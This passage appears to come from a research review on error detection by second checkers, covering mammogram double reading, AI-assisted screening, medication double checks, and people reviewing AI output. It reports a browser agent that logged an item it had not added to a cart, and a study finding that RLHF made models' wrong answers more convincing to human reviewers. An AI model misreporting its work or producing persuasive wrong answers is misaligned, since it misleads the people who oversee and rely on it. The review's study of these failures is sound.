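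Many of those 250 cancers were impossible to find. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw no sign of cancer in 69 percent of them, even in hindsight. If the same was true in the Netherlands, only about 50 of the 162 interval cancers were visible. The first reader would then have found 82 percent of the visible cancers, and the second 59 percent of those the first missed. This estimate is rough because it applies a Swiss figure to a Dutch programme, but it suggests that invisible cancers account for most of the shortfall. The rest fits the pattern in proofreading and spreadsheets, where the errors one person misses are harder than average for the next person to find.

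The second reader's ability also matters. Duijm's eight radiologists had detection rates from 51.5 to 75 percent, and their years of experience didn't predict who would do well. The two breast specialists among them found 25 of the 37 cancers that only a second reader caught. A programme might gain more by choosing its second readers carefully than by having everyone take a turn.

Nobody knows how the first readers would have performed alone. Coolen and colleagues point out that radiologists might read differently without a second reader. If they take less care when they know someone else will check, the "one reader" figures in these studies are too low, so the studies overstate what the second reader adds.

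### Replacing or supporting a reader with AI

Software has marked suspicious areas on mammograms since 1998, when the US Food and Drug Administration approved it for this use. According to Berlin, a 2011 study of 1.6 million American mammograms found that early versions raised false alarms without significantly increasing the number of cancers found. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* describes a better result from Britain, where one reader using the software found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women and two readers found 7.06, though the single reader recalled more women.

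The strongest evidence on newer systems comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms with low or intermediate scores, about 90 percent of the total, and two read those with high scores.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
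|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Detection rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44 percent less reading to do in the AI group. The figures in the first row come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, and the rest come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026).

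The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, since a screening method that misses fewer cancers should leave fewer to appear later. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. Gommers and colleagues had decided beforehand that the AI would pass if they could rule out a 20 percent increase, and it narrowly passed.

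Most of the rise in the detection rate comes from cancers that would not have appeared within two years. Gommers and colleagues divided the number of cancers found at screening by the total of those and the interval cancers. The AI group had about 75 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of these additional cancers would have surfaced later, perhaps at a worse stage, and others might never have caused trouble. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes the extra cancers as mostly small invasive ones that hadn't reached the lymph nodes, which is encouraging. The trial can't separate the effect of sorting the mammograms from the effect of marking them.

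Other studies, which used AI in different ways, mostly found that it doesn't reduce the number of cancers detected. In ScreenTrustCAD, also in Sweden, one radiologist plus AI found 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists, with a confidence interval from no change to 9 percent more. In a study in Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 5.7 per 1,000. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* advises against averaging these results with MASAI's, because the three studies addressed different questions. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports a similar rise in Germany, from 5.7 to 6.7 per 1,000 among 463,094 women, with no increase in recalls. The German study wasn't randomised, so the women whose mammograms were read with AI may have differed from the others.

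AI could help as a second reader if it misses different cancers from the ones people miss. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 British mammograms and followed the women for 39 months. The AI found 54.1 percent of the cancers, and the first human reader found 43.7 percent. Both rates look low partly because the longer follow-up adds cancers that weren't yet visible. The AI also flagged a quarter of the interval cancers, which the human readers had passed. When the researchers ran the system at 12 working sites, its scores differed, and they concluded that each threshold for recalling women would need readjusting.

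When two readers disagree, flagging a cancer helps only if the arbitrators accept the flag. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* replaced the second reader with AI for 50,000 women at two British centres and had 22 readers arbitrate the disputed cases. This arrangement performed about as well as two human readers. The arbitrators rejected many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it on some women who had cancer, which was found only between screenings or at the next one.

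## Double-checking medicines, and why two checkers miss the same errors

Hospitals check medicines at several points before they reach a patient. A pharmacist compares the medicine a technician has prepared with the doctor's order. For drugs that can easily do harm, such as insulin or chemotherapy, many hospitals also ask a second nurse to check the dose before the first one gives it. These checks ought to be easier than reading a mammogram, because the checker has an order to compare the medicine with.

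### What pharmacists catch

Jennifer Cina and colleagues observed one hospital pharmacy as it filled 140,755 doses over seven months. *Hospital pharmacy medication dispensing is highly accurate, but still inadequate*, a summary from AHRQ, the US government's health care research agency, reports that 5,075 doses (3.6 percent) contained an error. Pharmacists caught 4,016 of these (79 percent) in their routine check. The other 1,059, or 0.75 percent of all doses, would have left the pharmacy.

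More than 99 percent of the doses were correct when they left the pharmacy, but 96.4 percent had already been correct before anyone checked them. The pharmacists missed one error in five. Nearly a quarter of the missed errors could have harmed a patient, including 70 that could have caused serious harm and two that could have been life-threatening. Most of these potentially harmful errors were the wrong medicine, strength or form, which a pharmacist can usually see by comparing the product with the order.

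Pharmacists do better when researchers plant the errors. According to Pharmacy Times' *Double Checks Are Worth the Time They Take*, independent double checks found 93 to 97 percent of the errors planted in simulated orders and medication carts. The checks missed about one error in 20, compared with one in five in Cina's pharmacy.

Rarity doesn't seem to explain the gap. Planted errors are usually more common than real ones, which should help people find them. But in a 1998 study by Campbell and colleagues, a second check caught 95 percent of dispensing errors when the error rate was only 5 percent, not far above Cina's 3.6 percent. Tiredness may not explain much either. In a 2001 study, Grasha and colleagues planted errors and found that detection did not vary with workload or with how long the checker had been on shift. *Independent Double Checks*, a guide from the Institute for Safe Medication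 Practices in the United States, lists both studies.

The kind of error and the checker's effort are more likely explanations, though neither is proven. The planted errors may have been easier to catch than real ones, and a pharmacist who knows about a test may look harder than one working in a pharmacy that fills more than 600 doses a day, month after month.

An audit also suggests that everyday checking catches well under 95 percent of errors. Community pharmacists checked 5,700 prescriptions that were waiting for collection and found errors in 4.2 percent. If an earlier check had caught 95 percent of the errors, 84 percent of the prescriptions would have been wrong before that check (4.2 / 0.05), which is more than any pharmacy gets wrong. Either the earlier checks caught far less, or nobody had done them, or the auditors counted slips that pharmacists normally let pass.

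Many pharmacies record only the errors they catch, so their logs can't give a detection rate. *The road to safer dispensing* (Alivio, Teoh and Mukadam, 2025) reports that staff at an Australian hospital recorded 106 errors at the final check in 2023, out of 38,781 items (0.27 percent). The figure was 0.91 percent in 2014–15, before the hospital introduced barcode scanning. The scanners may well have prevented errors, but the figure would also fall if checkers caught fewer errors or wrote fewer down. Staff recorded no errors in March and 26 in October, from almost the same number of items.

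### What nurses catch at the bedside

Nurses often have to do more than match a product to an order. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to use a single or double check while treating a simulated patient with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The scenario contained two errors, a wrong vial and a wrong dose for the patient's weight. With a single check, 54 percent caught the wrong vial and 9 percent caught the wrong dose. With a double check, all caught the wrong vial, but only 33 percent caught the wrong dose.

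A nurse can find a wrong vial by reading its label, but has to redo the calculation to find a wrong dose. In two-thirds of cases, neither nurse did so successfully.

These percentages rest on small numbers. They are consistent with groups of 22 and 21, which would mean that single nurses caught the wrong dose twice and pairs caught it seven times. If double-checking made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 7 percent of the time. The pairs also did better than two independent checks at the single-nurse rates, which would catch 79 percent of the wrong vials and 17 percent of the wrong doses. This may be chance too, or the instruction to double-check may have made both nurses more careful.

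The difference between matching and reasoning also appears outside medicine. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs to spot trains on the wrong route. They were more accurate when they only had to match information than when they had to analyse and combine it. Pairs who checked independently were also more accurate than pairs who checked together.

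Telling checkers what to look for can matter even more than the type of task. In a 2010 simulation by White and colleagues, which ISMP describes, a second nurse with a checklist caught 15 percent of cases in which the medicine was for the wrong patient, and 80 percent when the checklist prompted the nurse to verify the patient's identity. ISMP concludes that a checklist should name the exact items to compare, because a general instruction to check the label against the order works less well. The code reviewers who were told to look for security flaws improved by a similar amount.

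Staff often skip parts of the check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving an opioid, the typical participant carried out one of the seven steps in the double-check. Of the participants, 55 percent noticed that the patient had a recorded allergy, and 60 percent noticed that the name on the wristband didn't match the electronic record.

Appelbaum, Clarke and colleagues (2019), in *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, used video to see where such checks fail. Fifteen teams of two doctors and two nurses treated a simulated baby in an emergency. They gave 180 doses, 52 of them wrong in some way. In 29 cases the nurses double-checked after the error had been made, and it still reached the patient. In 14 of these, they checked the step that was wrong and passed it. In the other 15, the check apparently didn't cover that step. In Drury's model of factory inspection,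 the 14 would be failures of decision and the 15 failures of search.

Appelbaum and colleagues counted a medication error only once the patient had received the drug, so their total may leave out mistakes that a double check corrected, and the nurses' detection rate could have been above zero. But staff noticed only two of the 52 errors afterwards, so a hospital that relied on staff reports would have heard about at most 4 percent of them.

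### Double checks on real wards

*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) describes a study on nine wards of a children's hospital, where observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who didn't know which doses a second nurse had checked then compared the observers' notes with the patients' records.

Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses, and nurses did one for 93.5 percent of them. But only 36 of the checks, about 1 percent, were independent. Nearly all the rest were primed, meaning the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. Doses that got a double check were about as likely to be wrong as doses that didn't. The odds ratio was 0.89 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), where 1 would mean no difference.

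If the second nurses had caught 79 percent of the remaining errors, as Cina's pharmacists did, the odds ratio would have been 0.21 or lower, far outside that interval. Part of the shortfall may come from errors that a double check isn't meant to catch. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to tell whether they work.

Double checks looked more useful when nurses chose to do them. Nurses asked for a second check on 416 of the 1,577 doses that didn't need one, and the odds of an error were 29 percent lower for these doses (confidence interval 5 to 46 percent lower). A nurse who chooses to ask may be unsure about something, and the colleague may take the request more seriously. Careful nurses may also ask more often, and would have made fewer mistakes anyway.

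Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, which comes to 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

An older study found a modest benefit from double-checking. According to *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, nurses made 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with single checks and 2.12 with double checks. If the two sets of medicines were otherwise alike, the second nurse caught about 29 percent of the errors the first had missed. Catching 95 percent would have cut the rate to 0.15.

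The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) found 13 studies, three of good quality. One of the three found significantly fewer errors with double checks, one found no association, and one measured only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 looked at harm to patients. The reviewers called the evidence insufficient, as did Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara in *Double checking the administration of medicines* (2012).

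PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* reads the same research more favourably, and says both of the good-quality studies that measured errors support double checks. One of the two is Douglass's trial, so the disagreement may partly be about how much weight to give small differences. Either way, only three of the 13 studies reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones, so most of this research can't show what independent checks would achieve.

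### ISMP's arithmetic

ISMP recommends a small number of independent double checks at the riskiest points, and supports this with a short calculation. Studies have found that independent checks catch up to 95 percent of errors, so a check can cut an error rate of 10 percent to 0.5 percent:

10% × (1 − 0.95) = 0.5%

"Up to 95 percent" is near the top of the range in ISMP's own table of studies. The table also includes a 2004 study by Jensen and colleagues of drug errors during anaesthesia, with a detection rate of 58 percent. Here is how much of a 10 percent error rate would remain at each detection rate ISMP lists.

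| Study | Errors to find | Detection rate with a second check | Errors left from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell | Dispensing errors | 95% | 0.5% |
| Grasha | Planted errors in pharmacy orders and carts | 95% | 0.5% |
| Jensen | Drug errors during anaesthesia | 58% | 4.2% |
| White, with a prompt | Wrong patient | 80% | 2.0% |
| White, without a prompt | Wrong patient | 15% | 8.5% |
| Douglass | Wrong vial | 100% | 0% |
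| Douglass | Wrong dose for the patient's weight | 33% | 6.7% |

The calculation assumes that errors on the ward resemble those in the study that produced the 95 percent figure. Both 95 percent figures come from pharmacies, where the checker mostly matches a product to an order. Douglass's result for the wrong dose suggests that if a ward's errors are mostly miscalculations, double-checking would miss about two-thirds of them.

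It also assumes that every check takes place. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, the share of doses that nurses double-checked as required ranged from 52 to 97 percent. If each check caught 95 percent of errors, a 10 percent error rate would fall to about 5.1 percent when nurses checked 52 percent of doses, and to about 0.8 percent when they checked 97 percent.

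The third assumption, and the easiest to overlook, is that the second person catches 95 percent of the errors that the first person missed. Those errors are not a random sample. If whatever led the first person to miss an error also affects the second, the second person will catch a smaller share of these errors than they catch when checking alone.

### Formulas for dependence

Engineers who estimate the risk of accidents have the same problem when they want to credit a plant with two human checks. The handbook that Swain and Guttmann wrote for the nuclear industry in 1983 deals with it by defining levels of dependence between two people. Let N be the chance that a checker working alone misses an error. If the first checker has already missed it, the chance that the second misses it too is:

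| Dependence | Second checker's miss rate | If N = 40% | Both miss, N = 40% | Both miss, N = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | N | 40% | 16% | 0.25% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 43% | 17% | 0.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 49% | 19% | 0.9% |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 70% | 28% | 2.6% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 40% | 5% |

The formula for high dependence gives the same result as if the second checker copied the first checker half the time and worked independently the other half. For moderate dependence, the second checker would copy one time in seven, and for low dependence, one time in 20.

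Dependence between two checkers increases missed errors by a larger factor when the checkers are good. If each checker misses 40 percent of errors, two highly dependent checkers let through 28 percent, compared with 16 percent for two independent ones, which is less than twice as many. If each misses 5 percent, the dependent pair lets through 2.6 percent (one error in 38), compared with 0.25 percent (one in 400) for the independent pair, about ten times as many.

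Swain and Guttmann set these levels by judgement, not by fitting them to experiments. For the five radiology comparisons of one reader with two, the formula fits if the second reader copied the first between 31 and 48 percent of the time, which is between moderate and high dependence. The same numbers could arise without any copying, because some abnormalities are so faint that nearly everyone misses them.

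We can't use the formulas to work out how dependent two people were unless we also know how often each would miss errors alone. In the older study of nurses, the second check left 71 percent of the errors in place. That could happen with high dependence if each nurse alone missed 42 percent of errors, or with no dependence if each missed 71 percent. In the first case the hospital should separate the two nurses, and in the second it should change how they check.

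### Why the second person misses it too

Some errors, which ISMP calls exogenous, come from the situation and not the person. Its examples include badly designed labels and unclear information. Endogenous errors, such as a slip in arithmetic, arise in one person's head. A second person doing the same sum will rarely make the same slip, but will find a confusing label just as confusing.

Two of the ten most serious errors in Appelbaum's simulations show how two checkers can make the same mistake. In both, the doctors looked up an antiviral drug in the standard British reference book and chose 105 mg when the baby needed 210 mg. The correct dose was on the next page. A colleague who opened the book at the same place could easily have chosen the same wrong dose, even without hearing what the doctors chose. In a third case, a nurse read the dose on the line above the right one on the chart, and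 the baby received ten times the correct amount of a sedative. Someone reading the chart independently would probably have looked at the right line.

A second check isn't independent if the first person gives away the answer. ISMP's example is a nurse who holds up a syringe and a vial and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" The colleague then only has to agree with the dose instead of working it out. In breast screening, by contrast, seeing that the first reader had passed a woman made no difference to how often the second reader recalled her. The harm in the insulin example may therefore come more from giving the second nurse a number they should have calculated than from the first nurse's confidence.

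Many nurses don't see this as a fault. In a 2016 study that ISMP cites, a quarter of practitioners thought independence was essential to a good double check, and three-quarters preferred to do the check together. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, describes primed checking as a way to satisfy a rule that two nurses must sign. Nurses were short of time and colleagues, and some thought repeating the check on a familiar patient was pointless. One said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

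That reasoning is hard to argue with because it will be correct nearly every time, but it is also the expectation that makes people miss rare errors.

Rank also interferes with double checks. *Double checking medicines* (2008) analysed 991 reports of drug errors and 40 interviews at a hospital in northern England. Errors had happened despite double checks, and the hospital's response apparently didn't examine how staff had done the check. The interviews pointed to deference to authority, reduced responsibility, automatic processing and lack of time. ISMP says that a person who senses a possible error may let a colleague talk them out of it. The patient then gets the wrong drug even though the second checker detected the error. Similarly, members of software inspection teams never reported some of the defects they had noticed.

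### Relying on the other person

A checker may also try less hard because someone else is checking. Conte and Jacobs (1997) argue in *Redundant systems influences on performance* that people differ from back-up machines because a person's effort depends on how reliable they think the rest of the system is. They contrast this with the traditional engineering view, in which safety rises in a straight line with the number of back-ups.

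Psychologists use the term "social loafing" for the loss of effort in a group. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* tested it with people who had to watch an automated system and cross-check it for failures. Those who worked in pairs and didn't expect feedback on their own performance made fewer cross-checks and found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone. The pairs' combined results were no better than one person's.

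A loss of 25 percent each usually isn't enough to wipe out the benefit of a second person. If someone working alone finds 80 percent of failures, each partner in a pair would find 60 percent, and together they would find 84 percent if their misses were independent. With independent misses, the pair would do worse than one person only if the lone worker found more than about 89 percent. So either people working alone in this experiment found nearly everything, or the two partners tended to miss the same failures as well as trying less hard.

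The loss disappeared when people expected feedback on their individual performance. They then checked about as much as people working alone, and the pair found more failures than one person did. This suggests that hospitals should record what each checker found before the two compare notes and tell each of them which errors they missed, since a second signature on a form does neither.

Helene Cymek of the Technical University of Berlin, who studies social loafing, sees the same risk in cockpits. In *Does Working With Robots Make Humans Slack Off?*, Pinker quotes her as saying that two pilots monitoring a dashboard "each reduce their effort". In a later study, Cymek and colleagues asked 44 volunteers to inspect electronic components for faults such as bad welds, and told some of them that the components had already been inspected. Pinker reports that people treat robots much as they treat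 human partners.

Evidence on two-person checks from outside health care is discouraging but limited. McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, found nine studies, covering aviation, chemical manufacturing, proofreading and visual search. None showed that two people detected errors better than one. Groups did outperform individuals in Panko's spreadsheet experiment, but each member had done a full check alone before the group met. Most of the nine studies were only of fair quality, and a small study can easily fail to show a real benefit.

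### Choosing a different second check

A second check adds most when it doesn't repeat the first. ISMP gives the example of a chemotherapy patient's body surface area, which helps to set the dose. The prescriber may calculate it, the electronic record recalculate it, and a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists confirm it, while nobody verifies that the drug is due on that day of the treatment cycle. Five independent checks of the surface area that each caught 90 percent of errors would miss only one error in 100,000, but all five would miss a drug ordered for the wrong day.

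Changing the method can help in the same way. Barcode scanning is more reliable than a second nurse at confirming the right patient and drug, according to ISMP, because it compares codes without relying on anyone's expectations of what they should be. But a scan can't show that a doctor ordered the wrong drug. ISMP thinks an independent check by a second nurse may be better for catching infusion pump programming errors and lines connected to the wrong place.

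In a pharmacy simulation that Pharmacy Times describes, participants were significantly better at finding other people's mistakes than their own, though the proofreading experiments gave only mixed evidence that people miss more of their own errors. When no second person is available, people can make a check of their own work somewhat more independent by waiting. ISMP says that checking one's own work hours or days later has proved valuable.

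Most attempts to improve double-checking have aimed at getting nurses to do it more often. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms, the lack of a second nurse, or a belief that the risk was low. Reminders, training with feedback, and barcode systems that track whether a check took place all seemed to help, although few studies had evaluated them well. But more checks won't necessarily mean fewer errors. On the children's wards, nurses already double-checked 93.5 percent of the doses they were supposed to, and nearly all of those checks began with one nurse giving the other information that could sway the result.

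## How often people catch errors in AI output

A person who checks AI output is in much the same position as the second nurse in a primed double check. The AI has already given an answer, and the checker only has to agree with it. Few studies of this kind of checking have so far reported what share of the errors people caught. The reported shares range from 12 to 89 percent, depending on the errors and on what the checkers were trying to do.

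### Working with AI agents

The newest figures come from work with AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks by themselves. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person worked with a lead agent and other agents called cogs. The person caught 12 percent of the cogs' errors in the first two experiments and 26 percent in the third.

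These rates aren't directly comparable with those from seeded-error studies. The agents also caught errors and may have fixed some before the person could see them, which would lower the person's share. The researchers could presumably count only the errors that someone eventually noticed, which would raise the person's share.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) suggests why people miss so many errors. In this controlled experiment, 36 people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a silent defect that the checks didn't catch. People readily identified the faulty code when the checks failed, but they often missed the silent defects and were often highly confident when they did.

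Some people ran only generic checks or never produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, which in Drury's terms is a failure of search. Others had the evidence but misinterpreted it, which is a failure of decision.

Before the experiment, Dissanayake's team interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said they looked at little of what an agent did unless something went wrong. Another said they checked a system's output at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing well. Researchers call this automation complacency, which means checking a system less carefully because it is usually right. A third user had become more careful after an AI system cited an article that didn't exist. Subtle errors don't cause visible failures like this one, so they don't prompt people to check more carefully.

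In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people using an agent that operates a web browser. In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology firm each gave the agent the same three tasks. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

| Task | Attempts | Wrong result |
|---|---|---|
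| Add a particular pizza to an online cart | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

Most of the wrong results on the recipe task occurred because the agent didn't scroll down to the appetiser section, although the section's heading was visible on the screen. In the one failure with the pizza, the agent logged that it had added three items to the cart when the cart contained only two, and the user read the log and believed it. These figures include only the errors that remained at the end. They don't give a detection rate because nobody recorded how many mistakes people corrected along the way.

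In the other two studies, people judged whether an agent's finished answer was right. They found the most errors when they saw a summary of what the task required and the fewest when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had been reasonable.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy rose by only 0.18 standard deviations, too small a change to mean much with 12 people. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations.

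A larger teaching experiment doesn't give a detection rate either. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes 917 students who used an AI system that sometimes gave them code with planted bugs, mostly small changes to an operator or a number. The students succeeded in 89.57 percent of their 2,636 sessions, but a student could get a working program without spotting the bug, for example by asking for the code again.

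### Does it help to know that the work is AI-made?

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Most knew that AI systems make mistakes, and many said they check the output, for example by comparing it with other online sources. A survey can't show how well they check.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) used eye tracking to test whether people read code differently when they believe an AI system wrote it. They recruited 32 practitioners from 20 software organisations, with an average of seven years' experience. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to 10 minutes per file. People had written all the code before ChatGPT was released, but the researchers labelled some passages as written by an invented tool, CodeForgeAI.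 Some participants saw a passage with the label and others saw the same passage without it.

Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60 percent for the more complex code. But the label didn't change how far their eyes jumped between resting points, which Khojah and colleagues use to measure thoroughness because short jumps suggest close reading. In interviews afterwards, 20 of the 32 said they had judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria. The extra time may also have causes other than suspicion, since the label highlighted the passage and included the prompt that had supposedly produced it, and 14 participants used the prompt in their review.

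The files contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't score whether anyone found them, and they told participants that their performance wouldn't be assessed. The experiment therefore gives no detection rate and can't show whether the extra looking helped. An earlier study that Khojah and colleagues cite found that people who looked at buggy code for longer also found more bugs. However, radiologists who miss an abnormality have usually looked straight at it, so time spent looking doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will recognise the problem.

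### Doctors and radiologists

The clearest measurement of people checking AI-written text comes from medicine. Some health systems use language models to draft replies to patients' messages, which a doctor then edits and sends. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. The researchers checked whether the doctors' edits corrected them.

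On average, the doctors missed 66.6 percent of the faulty drafts, a detection rate of about 33 percent. Only one of the 20 doctors fixed all four. At least 13 doctors missed each faulty draft, which accounts for 52 of the roughly 53 total misses the average implies, so 13 or 14 doctors must have missed each one.

Before the doctors edited the drafts, 22 percent were wrong, and about 15 percent were still wrong afterwards. Yet 90 percent of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75 percent agreed that they were safe to use. The doctors may have noticed somewhat more mistakes than they fixed, because a mistake they noticed but thought too minor to change would count as missed. But faulty drafts were common in this test, and people usually miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

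Radiologists did far better at proofreading. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review article, describes a test in which Gertz and colleagues added omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right confusions to 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists found 89.3 percent of the errors, and other qualified radiologists and trainees found 80.0 percent. The fastest person took 25.1 seconds per report.

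These rates are close to those for students looking for misspellings, which makes sense if many of the errors were visible on the page, as when a report mentions the left lung in one line and the right in the next. A wrong statement in a reply to a patient may read well, and the doctor could catch it only by comparing it with the patient's record or with medical knowledge. The tasks also differed, since the radiologists were looking for errors while the doctors were answering messages. In the code review experiment by Braz and colleagues, telling people what to look for raised detection from 12 to 54 percent, so the difference in task could account for much of the gap. Nobody has yet tested the same people on the same AI drafts with and without an instruction to look for errors.

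### Two results from 2024

Two older experiments raised the concern that people may become less able to judge AI output as the systems improve, and the newer ones haven't resolved it.

In an OpenAI study, McAleese and colleagues trained a version of ChatGPT, called CriticGPT, to write criticisms of code. They compared AI critics with contractors whom OpenAI paid to review code, and the AI critics caught more of the inserted bugs. The choice of bugs should, if anything, have favoured the contractors, because the team had asked for bugs that an AI critic missed at least some of the time. Raters also preferred the AI's criticisms to the contractors' in 63 percent of cases involving mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself. However, the AI critics reported bugs that didn't exist more often than the contractors did.

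*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects people's ability to catch errors. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers that they rate highly. Participants had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether answers from before and after this training were correct. The training made the answers more convincing but no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and by about 18 on programming problems.

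A miss rate therefore depends on the model as well as the reviewer. If a company measures how well its staff catch one model's mistakes and then switches to a model with more persuasive answers, staff may catch a smaller share of the new model's mistakes. An AI system that hid its errors on purpose would presumably be even harder to check.

Later work has mostly continued these two lines of research. The 2026 experiments with agents found the mismatch between people's confidence and accuracy that one would expect from Wen's results, but didn't test its cause. Researchers have also built many more AI critics and moved from checking short programs to checking whole scientific papers.

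### Invented citations

Language models sometimes cite sources that don't exist, and people whose job is to check these citations have missed them. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers submitted a filing that cited six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. The other side's lawyers couldn't find the cases, and the judge imposed a $5,000 fine. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia appeals court threw out a trial judge's order that relied on cases that don't appear to exist.

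Peer reviewers also miss errors in AI output. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and USENIX Security, a computer security conference, contained at least two references that an AI system had probably invented.

An invented citation is easy to recognise once someone looks it up, so the people who missed these almost certainly didn't look them up. The cases don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many invented citations lawyers, judges and reviewers caught before anyone else saw them. The conference figure does allow a rough upper limit. If reviewers had caught 90 percent of the papers with two or more invented references, and the conferences had rejected them, about a third of all submissions must have contained such references for one in twenty accepted papers still to have them. If authors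 had corrected the caught papers instead, the share would be half. Both shares seem far too high, so reviewers probably caught much less than 90 percent.

Some of those reviewers may have been AI systems. Naito cites an estimate that AI systems wrote 21 percent of the reviews for ICLR 2026, another AI conference, without human help.

### AI systems as reviewers

AI reviewers are easier to test than people because a researcher can give a model hundreds of faulty papers in an afternoon. The table includes *ProReviewer* (2026), which describes a system that investigates a paper step by step before writing its review. The other benchmarks were described earlier, in the discussion of how errors were planted.

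| Papers | Planted errors | Share the AI reviewers found | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in psychology | 100 | 30–71% | *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* |
| 15 in astrophysics | 177 | 1–71% | *Auditing AI peer reviewers* |
| 15 in machine learning | 180 | 2–81% | *Auditing AI peer reviewers* |
| 115 papers with one error each | 115 | 27% (best system) | *ProReviewer* |
| 55 conference submissions | 145 | 12%, or 22% with an instruction to verify | *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* |

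The best systems found about two to three times the share of errors that *BMJ* reviewers reported. But the errors were different, and no one has given the same papers to people and to these systems, so the table doesn't show that AI reviewers are better. The low figures in the last row come from two older models.

The systems in the psychology test were much better at catching wrong content than missing content. The best one caught 71 of the 100 errors, and all of the systems together caught 93. The seven that none of them caught were all omissions, in which the researcher had deleted something from a paper. In one, he removed the authors' statement that they had reported every measure and every exclusion of participants. Without that statement, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published the one that worked.

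Pooling helps because the systems miss partly different errors, but their misses are far from independent. If the 11 ranked systems had missed errors independently at their individual rates, together they would have missed almost none of the 100.

The test didn't measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, so someone using it would have had to read about 51 comments per paper to find seven planted errors. Some of the other comments may have been right, since the original papers had flaws of their own, but the user would have had to work out which.

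*Auditing AI peer reviewers* checked the systems' complaints about clean papers. For most systems, fewer than 10 percent of the complaints were clearly false. This figure is a share of complaints, not a false alarm rate. Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable. Among the leading systems, 30 percent of these complaints were false in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning.

The strongest systems found 57 to 73 percent of the errors graded as subtle, but not all of these errors are subtle in the sense used here. The grade covers ordinary typos as well as errors such as a changed sign in a minor term of an equation or a number that differs slightly from the one in the cited paper.

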